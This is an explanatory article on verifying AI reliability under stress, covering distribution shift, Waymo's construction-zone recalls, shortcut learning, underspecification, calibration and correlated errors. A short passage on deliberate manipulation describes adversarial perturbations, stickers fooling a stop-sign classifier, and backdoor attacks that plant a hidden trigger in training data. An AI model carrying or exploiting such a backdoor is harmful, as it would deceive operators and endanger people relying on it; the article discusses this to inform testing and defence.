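# Verifying that AI systems work reliably under stress when their predictions are uncertain

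## What it means to verify the reliability of an AI system

The reliability of an AI system is the probability that it performs its intended function for a stated period under stated conditions. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's *Concept Paper* of March 2024, which gives guidance on machine learning in aviation, takes this definition from a 1996 guideline on assessing the safety of civil aircraft equipment. Verifying reliability, in the everyday sense of the word, means gathering enough evidence that this probability is high enough for the job. Such evidence is hard to get for AI systems because a system that does well on average can still fail in fog, during a power cut or under attack, and because many of its outputs are probabilities, which no single event can prove right or wrong.

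### The obstacle detector

An imaginary vehicle has a camera and a neural network, a type of model whose behaviour comes from examples instead of written rules. The network outputs a probability that something is in the vehicle's way, and the vehicle brakes when that probability exceeds a threshold. The obstacle detector is allowed to miss at most 1 obstacle in 10,000 encounters, and 1% of encounters happen in fog. These numbers are made up to keep the arithmetic easy.

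The requirement allows 100 misses in a million encounters, 10,000 of which happen in fog. If the detector misses 1 obstacle in 200 in fog and 1 in 20,000 otherwise, it will miss 50 in fog and about 50 in all other weather. It therefore barely passes, even though its miss rate in fog is fifty times the overall rate that the requirement allows.

### Failure, envelope and evidence

A reliability figure means little by itself. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) hold in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that a reliability claim is valid only when it comes with a definition of failure, an operating envelope and documented evidence.

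The number of failures recorded for the obstacle detector depends on whether testers score pictures or whole encounters. Suppose the camera takes sixty pictures of a crate before the vehicle reaches it, and the network detects the crate only from the forty-first on, when the vehicle can no longer stop. Scoring each picture gives twenty successes, but the requirement is about encounters, and this encounter is a miss. For systems that do more than classify pictures, Pan and colleagues want the definition of failure to cover unacceptable processes, such as unauthorised actions and privacy breaches, as well as wrong results. They also describe a maintenance assistant that retrieves an outdated procedure, which a language model presents as current and a technician follows. The technician's action is wrong, yet no component seems to have failed on its own.

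The operating envelope is the set of conditions (places, weather, users, inputs, tools) that the claim covers. EASA uses the term "operational design domain", adapted from a standard for automated driving, and includes in it both the range of each operating condition and how often the different values occur. A change in these frequencies can make a system less reliable even when the range stays the same. For example, fog was already within the range on the obstacle detector's original road. If the detector is moved to a mountain road where 20% of encounters happen in fog, it will miss about 1,040 obstacles in a million, ten times the allowance, even though its miss rate in each condition is unchanged.

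Evidence of reliability comes from tests before deployment and from monitoring and incident analysis afterwards. According to Pan and colleagues, this evidence is valid only while conditions stay materially the same, so developers who change the model, a tool or a prompt must document the change and retest whatever it affects. A new camera on the obstacle detector would be enough to require this. Engineers often present the evidence in an assurance case, a structured written argument that a system is acceptably safe or reliable for a stated use.

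### Verification, validation and accuracy

In engineering, "verification" has the narrow meaning of checking that a system meets its written requirements. Validation is checking that a system that meets its requirements also does what its users need in real use. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of the AI risk framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines validation in terms of a "specific intended use". The obstacle detector's requirement, for example, limits misses but not needless braking. A detector that output 100% for every picture would pass verification because it would never miss an obstacle, but the vehicle would never be able to move. Validation would reveal this problem, and the remedy is to rewrite the requirement.

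Machine-learning developers also use "validation" in another sense. They set aside some examples as "validation data", which they use during training to adjust the model and to catch overfitting, which means fitting accidental patterns as if they were real. A good score on validation data therefore doesn't show that anyone has validated the system in the engineer's sense. The glossary of the US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), written for government test teams, defines both senses.

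For a model that sorts inputs into classes, accuracy is the share of test outputs that are correct. If 1 test picture in 100 contains an obstacle, a network that never reports one is 99% accurate. There are better measures, such as separate counts of misses and false alarms, but they still don't cover a stated period of operation, and they reflect only the conditions in the test set. Pan and colleagues treat average accuracy on a benchmark (a standard test set) as a measure of capability that does not settle whether a system is reliable. The score also describes only the network, while the requirement applies to the whole vehicle, including its brakes, a lens that gets dirty and the delay between picture and action. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* that a strong benchmark result for one model in a vehicle,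 drone or robot does not establish that the whole system behaves correctly, or that it fails safely when conditions change.

### How a learned model differs from written software

Programmers write the rules that conventional software follows. In machine learning, a training process adjusts the model's parameters, its internal numbers, to reduce its errors on a large number of examples. A computer-vision model may have hundreds of millions of parameters, and they generally have no straightforward meaning in terms of the problem, so nobody can look inside the obstacle detector and find a line of code that handles fog.

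Most verification techniques, as *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) points out, need a specification that reflects the system's requirements. Engineers can write one for a self-driving vehicle, such as that it must stop before it hits anything. For the neural network that detects obstacles in the vehicle's camera images, they would have to define in terms of pixels which images contain an obstacle. If they could do that, they would not need to train a network. The training examples therefore stand in for the specification, and any situation missing from the examples is missing from the specification too.

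Learned components disrupt some established practices more than others. *SoK* (2026) surveys product evaluation under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of IT products. In that scheme, a manufacturer lists the versions and key sizes it claims, and the tester checks them one at a time. A learned component has no such list, and people typically discover its failures rather than specify them in advance. On this account, what a requirement for a classifier should assert is an open question. In a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) takes a milder view, saying that the behaviour of learned systems "may be difficult to describe fully" through requirements and that assessors cannot separate it from the data and the learning process.

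Learned models can also be brittle, meaning that a very small change in input produces a sharply different output. The Department of Defense compares them with aircraft. An aircraft's limits of altitude, speed and weather are easy to state. Its behaviour within those limits mostly changes smoothly, and physics predicts the exceptions, such as the abrupt changes near the speed of sound. With many machine-learning techniques, abrupt changes can be scattered throughout the system's operating range, and usually no theory predicts where. The obstacle detector might find a crate at 40 metres and at 42 but miss it at 41. Standard statistical test plans assume that results between two tested points resemble the results at those points, so they tend to make such a system look more predictable than it is.

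### Why testers cannot try everything

For many AI components, the Department of Defense concluded in February 2025, traditional comprehensive testing is no longer feasible. It gives five reasons:

- Model outputs are inherently unpredictable in practice.
- Small changes in the input can change the output.
- Some models are complex and opaque.
- The parameter spaces have a very large number of dimensions.
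- The outputs depend in complex ways on the training data.

Rapid configuration changes add to the problem, because developers may replace a version before the test team has finished with it. Together, these factors make the results of particular tests weaker evidence about the system as a whole.

Nobody can test conventional software exhaustively, because even a program that takes two 64-bit numbers has more possible inputs than anyone could ever run. But testers can read the code, work out which inputs follow the same path, and try a few from each group. With a learned model, they can't identify these groups from the code or assume that the model will treat similar inputs alike. The guidebook classes systems whose rules were written by people as "just software", even if they are called AI, and accepts standard methods for testing them. For learned models, it recommends more testing, of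 a different kind. Test teams should measure average and worst-case performance separately, using statistical designs for the average and a deliberate search for failures for the worst case, with mathematical methods as a supplement.

### What a prediction asserts

Suppose an obstacle detector outputs a 3% probability that a scene contains an obstacle. Among many scenes with that output, about 3 in 100 should contain one, so the probability may still have been right even if this scene does. Only a long series of predictions can show whether the stated probabilities match observed frequencies, which is called calibration. For a system that outputs a range or set of answers, a long series is also needed to measure coverage, which is how often the range or set contains the true answer.

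The vehicle brakes when the probability of an obstacle exceeds a threshold, and choosing that threshold requires weighing the harm of a collision against the harm of an unnecessary stop. If a collision counts as 99 units of harm and an unnecessary stop as 1, then at probability *p* driving on has an expected harm of 99*p* and braking has an expected harm of 1 − *p*. Braking is the better choice once *p* exceeds 1%, so at 3% the vehicle should brake even though the road is very probably clear. The brakes receive only the command, not the probability. Zheng and colleagues warn against letting later components treat uncertain predictions as unquestionable facts. They want a perception component to pass on an estimate of its uncertainty and the conditions under which its prediction should hold.

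Predictive uncertainty, or how unsure a prediction is, comes from two sources. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance in the world, as with a coin toss. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's lack of knowledge, and it is the only kind that more data can reduce. *Rapid Trust Calibration through Interpretable and Uncertainty-Aware AI* (Tomsett, Preece and colleagues, 2020) describes both, and illustrates epistemic uncertainty with a classifier for enemy vehicles that is shown a camouflage pattern absent from its training images.

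Fog can cause both kinds of uncertainty at once. Dense fog may hide the crate from the camera completely. No amount of training will fix that, but a radar would help. Thin fog may leave the crate visible but make the picture unlike anything in the training set, in which case training on foggy pictures would help.

The division between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is less clear in research practice than in theory. In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) found that researchers had defined epistemic uncertainty in terms of densities, information and variances, which are different quantities. They argued that two concepts are too few for everything researchers want to measure. *Position* (2026) reports that definitions of epistemic uncertainty still vary widely and that recent studies question whether the two parts form a coherent whole.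 The terms remain useful for describing where doubt comes from, but a number labeled "epistemic" should be reported with its formula.

### Stress conditions

Stress conditions are rare, degraded, hostile or hurried circumstances at or beyond the edge of the operating envelope. The military operations that Tomsett and colleagues have in mind involve all four kinds.

Rare environments are those that barely appear in the training and test data, such as fog for the obstacle detector, or a campaign that changes so fast that data from earlier operations no longer describes it. Stress can also come from degraded sensors and networks. A slow, unreliable field network can cut AI software off from central computers and leave it running on low-power devices. In medicine, *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Biosignal Applications* mentions that a lead may come loose during a recording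 of the body's electrical signals. Another source of stress is deliberate manipulation. In an example from EASA, someone projects images onto a runway, and a landing aid warns the pilot of an object that is not there. Time pressure affects both people and machines. During an operation, nobody has time to clean and label new data for retraining, and analysts may have to rely on an ally's software that they have never used.

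EASA suggests that regulators ask applicants whether their validation evidence covers normal, abnormal and edge-case conditions. The answer depends on the operating conditions the applicant has defined for the system, and on what it expects of the system outside them. *Reliability for AI in UK Defence*, a training card for Ministry of Defence project teams, uses "reliability" to mean consistent performance within defined parameters. It uses "robustness" to mean coping with inputs outside the intended design without failing catastrophically, which is a much weaker requirement. EASA sets a higher standard for robustness, under which the system should maintain its level of performance in all foreseeable conditions.

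The obstacle detector's operating envelope includes fog, so every miss in fog counts towards its miss rate. If the manufacturer redefined the envelope to exclude fog, the miss rate would fall from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 20,000 without any change to the detector. The vehicle would then need a way to recognise fog and respond safely.

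## Why AI systems fail in unusual conditions

For *How Do Engineers Perceive Difficulties in Engineering of Machine-Learning Systems?* (2019), Fuyuki Ishikawa and Nobukazu Yoshioka surveyed 278 practitioners in Japan. The practitioners found it especially difficult to agree with customers on what a system should achieve, and to test and assure its quality. These difficulties are related because engineers learn how accurate a model is only after training it, and then only for inputs like those in the test set, so they can promise customers little about how it will perform on other inputs.

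Doubt is also common among engineers who use AI but don't build it. In Stack Overflow's 2025 survey of software developers, 46% said they distrusted the accuracy of AI tools, up from 31% a year earlier, and 33% said they trusted it. The question was about everyday programming help, so the answers show general distrust and are only weak evidence about how AI performs in unusual conditions such as fog or power cuts.

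Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis write in *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* (2026) that good test results rest on assumptions that nearly always hold in a laboratory: the data are plentiful and representative, conditions stay the same between testing and use, nobody has tampered with the inputs, and the hardware works. In a disaster, these assumptions tend to fail at the same time. A damage-assessment system may have to assess a kind of disaster that was not in its training data, using a sensor that the disaster has broken, and it will usually still give confident answers.

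### Distribution shift

A test score is an average over the conditions in the test set. If condition *c* makes up a share *w* of cases, and the system fails at rate *e* in that condition, the overall failure rate is the sum of *w* × *e* over all conditions. This sum can change in several ways under distribution shift, which is a difference between the data a model was trained or tested on and the data it receives in use.

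The share of each condition may change, as it did when the obstacle detector moved to a foggy mountain road. Testers who have measured the failure rate in each condition can then recalculate the total failure rate. They cannot do this if a condition was missing from the test set, because the test provides no information about its failure rate. The failure rate within a familiar condition can also change, for example when the lens gets dirty.

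The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), a chapter of a report for the US Air Force, gives examples of how operating conditions can differ from training data. A model with no training data from below-freezing weather will be inaccurate in it. Landscapes in satellite images change slowly, dirt builds up on sensors, and an update to a sensor's software can shift the data. Slow shifts are hard to notice because each day looks like the one before. According to the report, models cannot robustly detect when an input lies outside their training data. An obstacle detector may therefore output a 1% chance of an obstacle for a scene unlike any it has seen.

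### Waymo's construction-zone recalls

Freeway construction caused repeated failures in 2026 for Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car company. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), filed with the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, describes these failures. In six events on 11 and 19 April, Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones that had been planned in advance. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its operations handled closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and entered active construction.

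Waymo restricted freeway driving again and decided on 8 June to conduct a recall by updating the cars' software. The new software was better at recognising construction zones, gave them more weight relative to other hazards, and slowed the car when it might be in one. Waymo began restoring freeway service on 25 June, and every affected car had the update by 29 June.

The problem came back in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November. Citing the November recall filing, *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that Waymo updated its software on 6 November to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes, but three more cars entered coned-off lanes three days later.

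California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. According to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, the department cited "recurring incursions" into zones where construction workers were present, which it said had continued after the corrective action that followed the May incidents. It also cited a car that appeared to try to get around a traffic break, in which police vehicles slow the traffic behind them. *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026) reports that the order covers carrying passengers and driverless testing, and lasts until Waymo shows that it has corrected the problem. Waymo then stopped freeway rides outside California too. It had offered them in the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). The company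 still planned to test on freeways with a trained specialist in the car, according to Paoletto (2026) in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*.

News reports give different figures for the number of cars, partly because there were several recalls. The June recall covered 3,871 vehicles, all of which had Waymo's fifth-generation driving system and could drive on freeways without a human driver. The November recall for closed lanes covered 4,488 vehicles, according to Rivers, and included the sixth generation. At the end of November, that recall still had no permanent remedy.

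Waymo said its system may have failed to recognise the construction zone in the May incidents, given too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, or both. The second fault could occur even if the cameras and the network detected every cone. A flood recall earlier in the year shows that a car can detect a hazard and still not respond safely. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a Waymo car on a faster road that detected a flooded lane it might be unable to cross "may slow but not stop". A test that measured only flood detection would not have revealed this failure to stop.

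Waymo's interim remedy for both floods and closed lanes was to restrict where and when its cars drive. According to NHTSA, Waymo tightened the weather limits and updated the maps on all 3,791 cars in the flood recall. It also took the cars off freeways in November. This is a sensible response to an unsolved fault, but it doesn't make the cars any better at handling a flood or a construction zone.

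A second November recall concerned people directing traffic. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that a Waymo car followed an officer's directions and then was in a collision after the officer was briefly obstructed. An ordinary test of whether the car understands hand signals could easily miss this problem, because it begins when the signals are no longer visible. The same article reports a federal inquiry into Waymo cars that passed stopped school buses. Most of those violations happened after Waymo said it had deployed a fix.

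Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the autumn incidents in closed lanes. The number of incidents doesn't give a failure rate, since that would require knowing how many closures the cars passed correctly. But two rounds of corrections failed to remove the behaviour, which is strong evidence against assuming that a software update works before it has been tested on closures laid out differently from the ones that prompted it. It is less certain that missing training examples caused the failures. Distribution shift could plausibly explain why the cars didn't recognise the zones, but the June filing describes what the cars did without tracing it to the training data.

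### Shortcut learning

A model may also fail in new conditions because of shortcut learning, in which it relies on a cue that merely accompanies the right answer in its training data. If most of the obstacle detector's crate pictures came from a test track with yellow kerbs, the network could score well by detecting yellow kerbs. Held-out pictures from the same track would not reveal the mistake, because they have the same kerbs.

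In a 2018 study, John Zech and colleagues trained a network to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from two US hospital systems. About 34% of the X-rays from one system showed pneumonia, against about 1% from the other. The network could also identify almost perfectly which system an X-ray came from, so it could predict pneumonia fairly well without using any evidence from the lungs. The researchers measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with the disease than to one without it. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. The network's AUC was 0.93 on new X-rays from the same two systems and 0.82 on X-rays from a third.

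Hospitals were already using a model from Epic, a large US supplier of hospital record systems, to warn staff about patients likely to develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic reported AUCs of 0.76 to 0.83, but when Andrew Wong and colleagues checked the model in 2021 on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, they found an AUC of 0.63. At the alert threshold they studied, the model missed 67% of patients with sepsis, even though it raised alerts for 18% of all hospital stays. Only 12% of the patients who triggered an alert had sepsis.

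Later work suggested that part of the model's apparent skill came from signs that doctors already suspected a problem. Fahad Kamran and colleagues reported in 2024 that its AUC was 0.87 when they counted predictions from the whole hospital stay. It fell to 0.62 when they counted only predictions from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 0.53 when they stopped at the first order for a blood culture, a test that doctors request when they suspect infection. Doctors order tests and treatment after they notice something wrong, so these orders are missing from the cases nobody has noticed yet, where a warning would help most.

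Distribution shift also affected the model. When COVID-19 reached the United States in 2020, daily sepsis alerts across 24 hospitals rose by 43% while the number of patients fell by 35%. The University of Michigan's hospital switched the model off because of spurious alerts. Epic redesigned it in 2022 to rely less on doctors' orders for antibiotics, and advised hospitals to train the new version on their own patients' data before using it. The 2021 and 2024 results are for the original version and do not measure the new version's performance.

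### Underspecification

A developer who checks for shortcuts may still be unable to tell a good model from a bad one by its test score. A training task is underspecified when many different models fit the data equally well. Alexander D'Amour and colleagues described this problem in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), starting with a simple epidemic model that involves no neural network.

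In that model, each infected person infects others at a rate of *β* per day and stays infectious for *D* days on average. While almost everyone is still susceptible, the number of infected people grows at a rate of *β* − 1/*D* per day. Early case counts therefore determine only the difference between the two terms. For example, *β* = 0.2 with *D* = 10 and *β* = 0.6 with *D* = 2 both give growth of 0.1 per day, so they fit the early data equally well.

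Their forecasts are very different. Each infected person initially infects *R* = *βD* others, which is 2 in the first case and 1.2 in the second. At the peak of the epidemic, the infected share of the population is 1 − (1 + ln *R*)/*R*, or about 15% in the first case and 1.5% in the second. A separate measurement of how long people stay infectious would distinguish the two cases, whereas more early data of the same kind would hardly help.

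D'Amour and colleagues found the same pattern in image recognition. They trained 50 networks with the same design on the same pictures, changing only the random numbers used to start training. The networks' accuracies varied by about a tenth of a percentage point on the standard test set, but by more than twenty times as much on pixelated versions of the pictures. Networks that detect eye disease also varied more on pictures from a type of camera absent from their training data. If a developer had picked the network with the best standard score, how it behaved under stress would have been more or less a matter of chance.

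Shakhovska and colleagues formalize this observation as a theorem. They consider a model *f* and an input signal *v* that equals zero in every test example. A second model, *f′*, is identical except that it adds *W* × *v* to its score. The two models therefore give the same output for every test example, so they must have the same accuracy, calibration and coverage, however large the test set is. If *v* becomes 1 in use, the second model's score shifts by *W*, which can be enough to reverse its decisions. For the obstacle detector, *v* might be a pattern of glare that appears only when headlights shine into fog.

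The paper presents this as proof that such pairs of models exist, but does not claim that most deployed models contain a hidden signal of this kind. It also shows that *v* need not be exactly zero. In experiments with a signal that varied slightly during testing, the two models' coverage differed by less than half a percentage point, while a measure of how they reached their decisions still differed widely.

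The paper concludes that certifying a model against this type of failure requires access to its internal workings, which a buyer doesn't have if they can only send inputs to a supplier's model and read the answers. This conclusion depends on the theorem's restriction to tests on data from the original conditions. A test that included headlights in fog would distinguish the two models by their outputs alone, but someone would first have to think of testing that condition.

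### Deliberate manipulation of inputs

An attacker can search for inputs that testers didn't think of. In 2014, Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Christian Szegedy offered a simple explanation of why very small changes can be enough to make a model fail. Suppose a model multiplies each pixel's brightness by a weight and adds up the results. An attacker who knows the weights can brighten every pixel with a positive weight and darken every pixel with a negative one, so that every small change raises the score.

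Suppose a model scores an image with a weighted sum of its million pixels, where each weight has size 0.01 and a pixel value of 1 is full brightness. Changing every pixel by 0.001 in the direction that raises the score increases it by 1,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.001 = 10. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically move the score by only about 0.01. Real networks are more complicated than a weighted sum, but the calculation explains why a model that works well under random noise can still fail easily when small changes are chosen deliberately.

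Attackers can cause an image classifier to make errors by altering a physical object, without access to the image file. In 2018, Kevin Eykholt and colleagues reported that they put black and white stickers on a real stop sign, filmed it from a moving vehicle, and found that a network classified it as a speed limit sign in 84.8% of the video frames. They tested only the sign classifier, so this is not the failure rate of a self-driving car, which might also have a map that shows the stop sign.

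Simple physical deception can work too. In *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), Paul Scharre describes a US military trial of a system that had learned to detect people from recordings of marines walking around. Eight marines then tried to reach it undetected, and all eight succeeded. Some somersaulted, two hid under a cardboard box and one dressed as a fir tree. They only needed to think of ways to move that were unlikely to be in the network's training data, and didn't need to know its weights.

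The National Academies consider backdoor attacks particularly insidious. An adversary plants examples in the training data so that the model behaves normally until a chosen trigger appears, such as a certain marking on a vehicle. The trigger corresponds to *v* in the theorem, and ordinary test data won't contain it. The Academies call testing against every possible trigger intractable, and recommend protecting the training data and monitoring the model in use. They add that ordinary weaknesses in software and networks often matter more than attacks designed for AI.

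### Errors with a common cause

Designers often try to compensate for an unreliable component by using it many times or adding a second one. This works well only if the errors are independent. Suppose the obstacle detector misses 10% of single frames, and the vehicle fails to brake only if the detector misses ten frames in a row. If the misses are independent, the probability of failing to brake is 0.1^10, or 1 in 10 billion. The requirement allows 1 in 10,000, so the failure rate appears to be a million times lower than required.

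Suppose that fog is present in 1% of encounters and always hides the obstacle in all ten frames. The probability of ten misses is then at least 1 in 100, a hundred times the allowance. The detector still misses 10% of frames overall if it misses about 9.1% in clear weather (0.99 × 9.1% + 0.01 × 100% ≈ 10%). A single-frame miss rate of 10% is therefore compatible with missing all ten frames in 1 in 10 billion encounters or in 1 in 100.

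Even if fog hides the obstacle completely in only 1 foggy encounter in 200, the overall probability of ten misses is 0.01 × 0.005, or 1 in 20,000. That is half of the allowance and 500,000 times the figure for independent misses. The single-frame miss rate would rise by only about 0.005 percentage points, too little for most tests to detect, so testers have to score whole encounters and include foggy ones.

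Adding a radar would help in dense fog because fog affects radar much less than it affects cameras. Taking more frames or adding a second camera would not help. If 1% of encounters happened in dense fog, which always blinded the camera, and the radar independently missed 10% of obstacles, both would fail in fog in 1 in 1,000 encounters. They could still fail together for other reasons, such as a shared power supply, a dirty bumper or a fault in the software that combines their outputs.

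Reliability engineers often describe such dependence with a beta factor, the share of a component's failures that also disable its partner. If two channels each fail once in 1,000 uses and their failures are independent, they fail together once in a million uses. If 5% of the failures have a common cause, they fail together about once in 20,000 uses, and making their separate faults rarer would barely improve that. The 5% is hard to justify because the events that disable both channels are the ones testers see least often.

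Building the second channel separately doesn't guarantee that it will fail independently of the first. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this for conventional software in 1986, using 27 versions of one program that students at two universities had written from the same specification. In a million tests, two or more versions failed on the same input 1,255 times, far more than independence would predict. Some inputs were harder, and different programmers made mistakes on the same ones. Learned models can have even more in common, including training data. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Elliot Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 language models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time.

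Vehicles in a fleet share a common cause of failure because they all run the same software. In its June filing, Waymo estimated that 100% of the recalled vehicles had the defect, and on 18 May seven of them entered construction lanes. When one human driver misreads a row of cones, the next driver is no more likely to misread it, unless the cones are misleading. Shared software also allows a correction that works to reach every car within days.

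### Comparing AI with people in the same conditions

People also do worse in fog, in snow and under time pressure, so a drop in an AI system's performance doesn't prove that a person would have done better. The fair comparison is with people in the same conditions, which overall averages don't provide. Waymo says that its cars outperform comparable human drivers, and its mileage record is relevant to that claim, but average crash rates don't show whether people enter coned-off freeway lanes less often than its cars do.

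Mohamed Abdel-Aty and Shengxuan Ding made a fairer comparison in 2024 by matching crashes of automated vehicles with crashes of human-driven ones. Automated driving had lower odds of a crash in most situations, but its odds were 5.25 times those of human drivers at dawn or dusk and 1.98 times in turns. The study relied on crash reports, which don't record how many miles each type of vehicle drove at dusk, and its data predate today's robotaxi fleets. The size of the difference may be wrong for today's cars, but the reversal is still a good reason to compare each condition separately.

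Snow can sharply reduce the accuracy of military image recognition. In February 2024, Bloomberg reported on the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps and its use of Maven, a Pentagon system that finds objects such as tanks in aerial and satellite images. Human analysts identified objects correctly about 84% of the time, compared with about 60% for Maven, and Maven's accuracy could drop below 30% in snow. However, the published comparison gave no human score for snowy images. If analysts' accuracy also dropped to 30%, there would be no case for preferring them in those conditions. The figures are also nearly three years old, so they are weak evidence of how well current models would do.

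The US Air Force has compared people and AI under time pressure in a series of experiments on planning attacks. In September 2025, Major General Robert Claude said that AI tools had produced ten plans in about eight seconds, while human staff took about sixteen minutes to produce three. Not all of the AI plans were workable. In another experiment, the Air Force reported that people took about 19 minutes and that 48% of their plans were viable and tactically valid, compared with 97% of the best AI tool's plans. This result challenges the assumption that people are the safer choice when time is short. However, the experiment compared the best tool with people in general, on simulated problems, so it doesn't show how the tool would perform with damaged sensors or an enemy trying to mislead it.

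Laboratory studies of vision provide the most controlled comparisons, because researchers can show people and networks the same distorted pictures. Robert Geirhos and colleagues found in 2018 that people did better than networks with nearly every distortion. A network trained on one type of distortion could beat people on that type and still do badly on another. By 2021, after 85,120 trials with 90 people, they found that the best networks matched or exceeded people on most distorted test sets. The networks and the people still tended to get different pictures wrong, so a person may be a useful check on a network even when the network is more accurate, if the person can see the picture clearly and has time to look at it.

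## How uncertainty in predictions is measured and why it is hard to check

If an obstacle detector outputs an 80% probability of an obstacle, a single look at the road cannot prove that probability right or wrong. An unlikely outcome can follow a well-founded forecast, and a correct prediction can rest on poor grounds. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) makes both points about decisions on people.

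Even a large group of predictions shows only approximately how accurate the detector's probabilities are. Among *n* outputs of 80%, the share with an obstacle will typically differ from 80% by about √(0.8 × 0.2/*n*) through chance alone, which is 4 percentage points for 100 outputs and 2 for 400. Collecting 400 such outputs in fog would take about 400,000 encounters if 1% of all encounters are foggy and the detector outputs about 80% in a tenth of those. Floods and power cuts provide far fewer such outputs than fog does.

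Testers also have to choose which group of predictions to judge an output by. A foggy picture with an output of 80% belongs with all 80% outputs and also with the smaller group of 80% outputs in fog, and the system may be right more often in one group than in the other. Mukundan and colleagues raise the same problem for a job applicant, who can resemble past employees on every recorded feature and still differ in unrecorded ways.

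### Calibration

Calibration requires events with a stated probability *p* to happen in a share *p* of cases, and researchers usually check this for the model's confidence, which is the highest probability it gives to any answer. They sort the test predictions into bins by confidence and compare each bin's average confidence with its accuracy. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap:

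ECE = Σ (*n*/*N*) × |accuracy − average confidence|

The sum runs over the bins, *n* is the number of predictions in a bin and *N* is the total number. The Brier score needs no bins. For a detector with two possible answers, it is the average squared difference between the predicted probability *p* and the outcome *y*, which is 1 if there was an obstacle and 0 if there was not:

Brier score = (1/*N*) Σ (*p* − *y*)²

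Lower is better for both ECE and the Brier score, but they can rank models differently. For example, suppose two detectors estimate the probability of an obstacle in each of 1,000 pictures, half of which contain one. Detector A outputs 50% for every picture. Its confidence and accuracy are both 50%, so its ECE is 0, even though it can't tell which pictures contain an obstacle. Detector B outputs 90% for 500 pictures, 400 of which contain an obstacle, and 10% for the other 500, 100 of which contain one. It is always 90% confident in its answer but is right 80% of the time, so its ECE is 0.10. The Brier score is 0.25 for A and 0.17 for B, so it ranks B as better, while ECE ranks A as better.

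Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) explain in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* that the Brier score equals uncertainty − resolution + reliability. Uncertainty is the variability of the outcomes, which is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for both detectors. Resolution measures how far the observed frequency in each group of predictions differs from the overall frequency, and is 0 for A and 0.3² = 0.09 for B. "Reliability" here means the squared calibration gap, which is 0 for A and 0.1² = 0.01 for B.

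A calibration error from a small test set is hard to interpret. In a bin with 20 predictions of 80%, the observed share will miss 80% by about 7 percentage points on average even if the model is perfectly calibrated. The result also depends on where researchers draw the bins, as Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) note in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*

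Averaging can hide poor calibration in rare conditions. Suppose that when the detector's confidence is 90%, it is right 90.5% of the time in clear weather and 40% of the time in fog. If 1% of these encounters are in fog, its overall accuracy at that confidence is about 90%, so the measured calibration error is almost zero.

The Brier score changes very little when a small probability is wrong. If a certain kind of scene contains an obstacle 2% of the time and the detector outputs 0%, the score rises by only 0.02², or 0.0004, on average. But if the vehicle brakes whenever the probability exceeds 1%, that error makes it drive on when it should brake. The log score, which averages −ln of the probability given to the actual outcome, would become infinite as soon as one obstacle appeared. However, according to Ovadia and colleagues, it can overemphasise very small probabilities.

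### Discrimination

Two detectors can be equally accurate and perfectly calibrated without being equally informative. Suppose both are right 80% of the time. The first always reports 80% confidence. The second reports 95% confidence in half the cases and 65% in the rest, and is right at those rates. Only the second detector's confidence can be used to identify which half needs a closer look. Its confidence has some discrimination, meaning that it tends to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones.

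Researchers can measure discrimination with the AUC, here the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. They can also discard the least confident 10% of predictions and see whether accuracy on the rest improves. This second test is closer to actual use, since a vehicle might hand uncertain cases to a driver.

Poor calibration is easier to repair than poor discrimination. If a model always has 95% confidence when it is right and 90% when it is wrong, a developer can change the 95% to 100% and the 90% to 0%. If its confidence is 95% in both cases, no adjustment of the numbers will separate the errors from the correct predictions.

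### How models produce their probabilities

The last layer of a classifier produces a raw score *z* for each answer, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

probability of an answer = exp(*z*/*T*) / Σ exp(*z*/*T*)

The sum covers all the answers, and *T*, the temperature, is normally 1. At that temperature, raw scores of 4 for "obstacle" and 0 for "clear" give a 98% probability of an obstacle. Raising *T* to 2 lowers the probability to 88%. In temperature scaling, developers choose the *T* that gives the best log score on held-out examples. Changing *T* doesn't change which answer is most probable, and when there are only two answers, it doesn't change how the predictions rank by confidence either. Temperature scaling therefore improves the obstacle detector's calibration without changing its discrimination.

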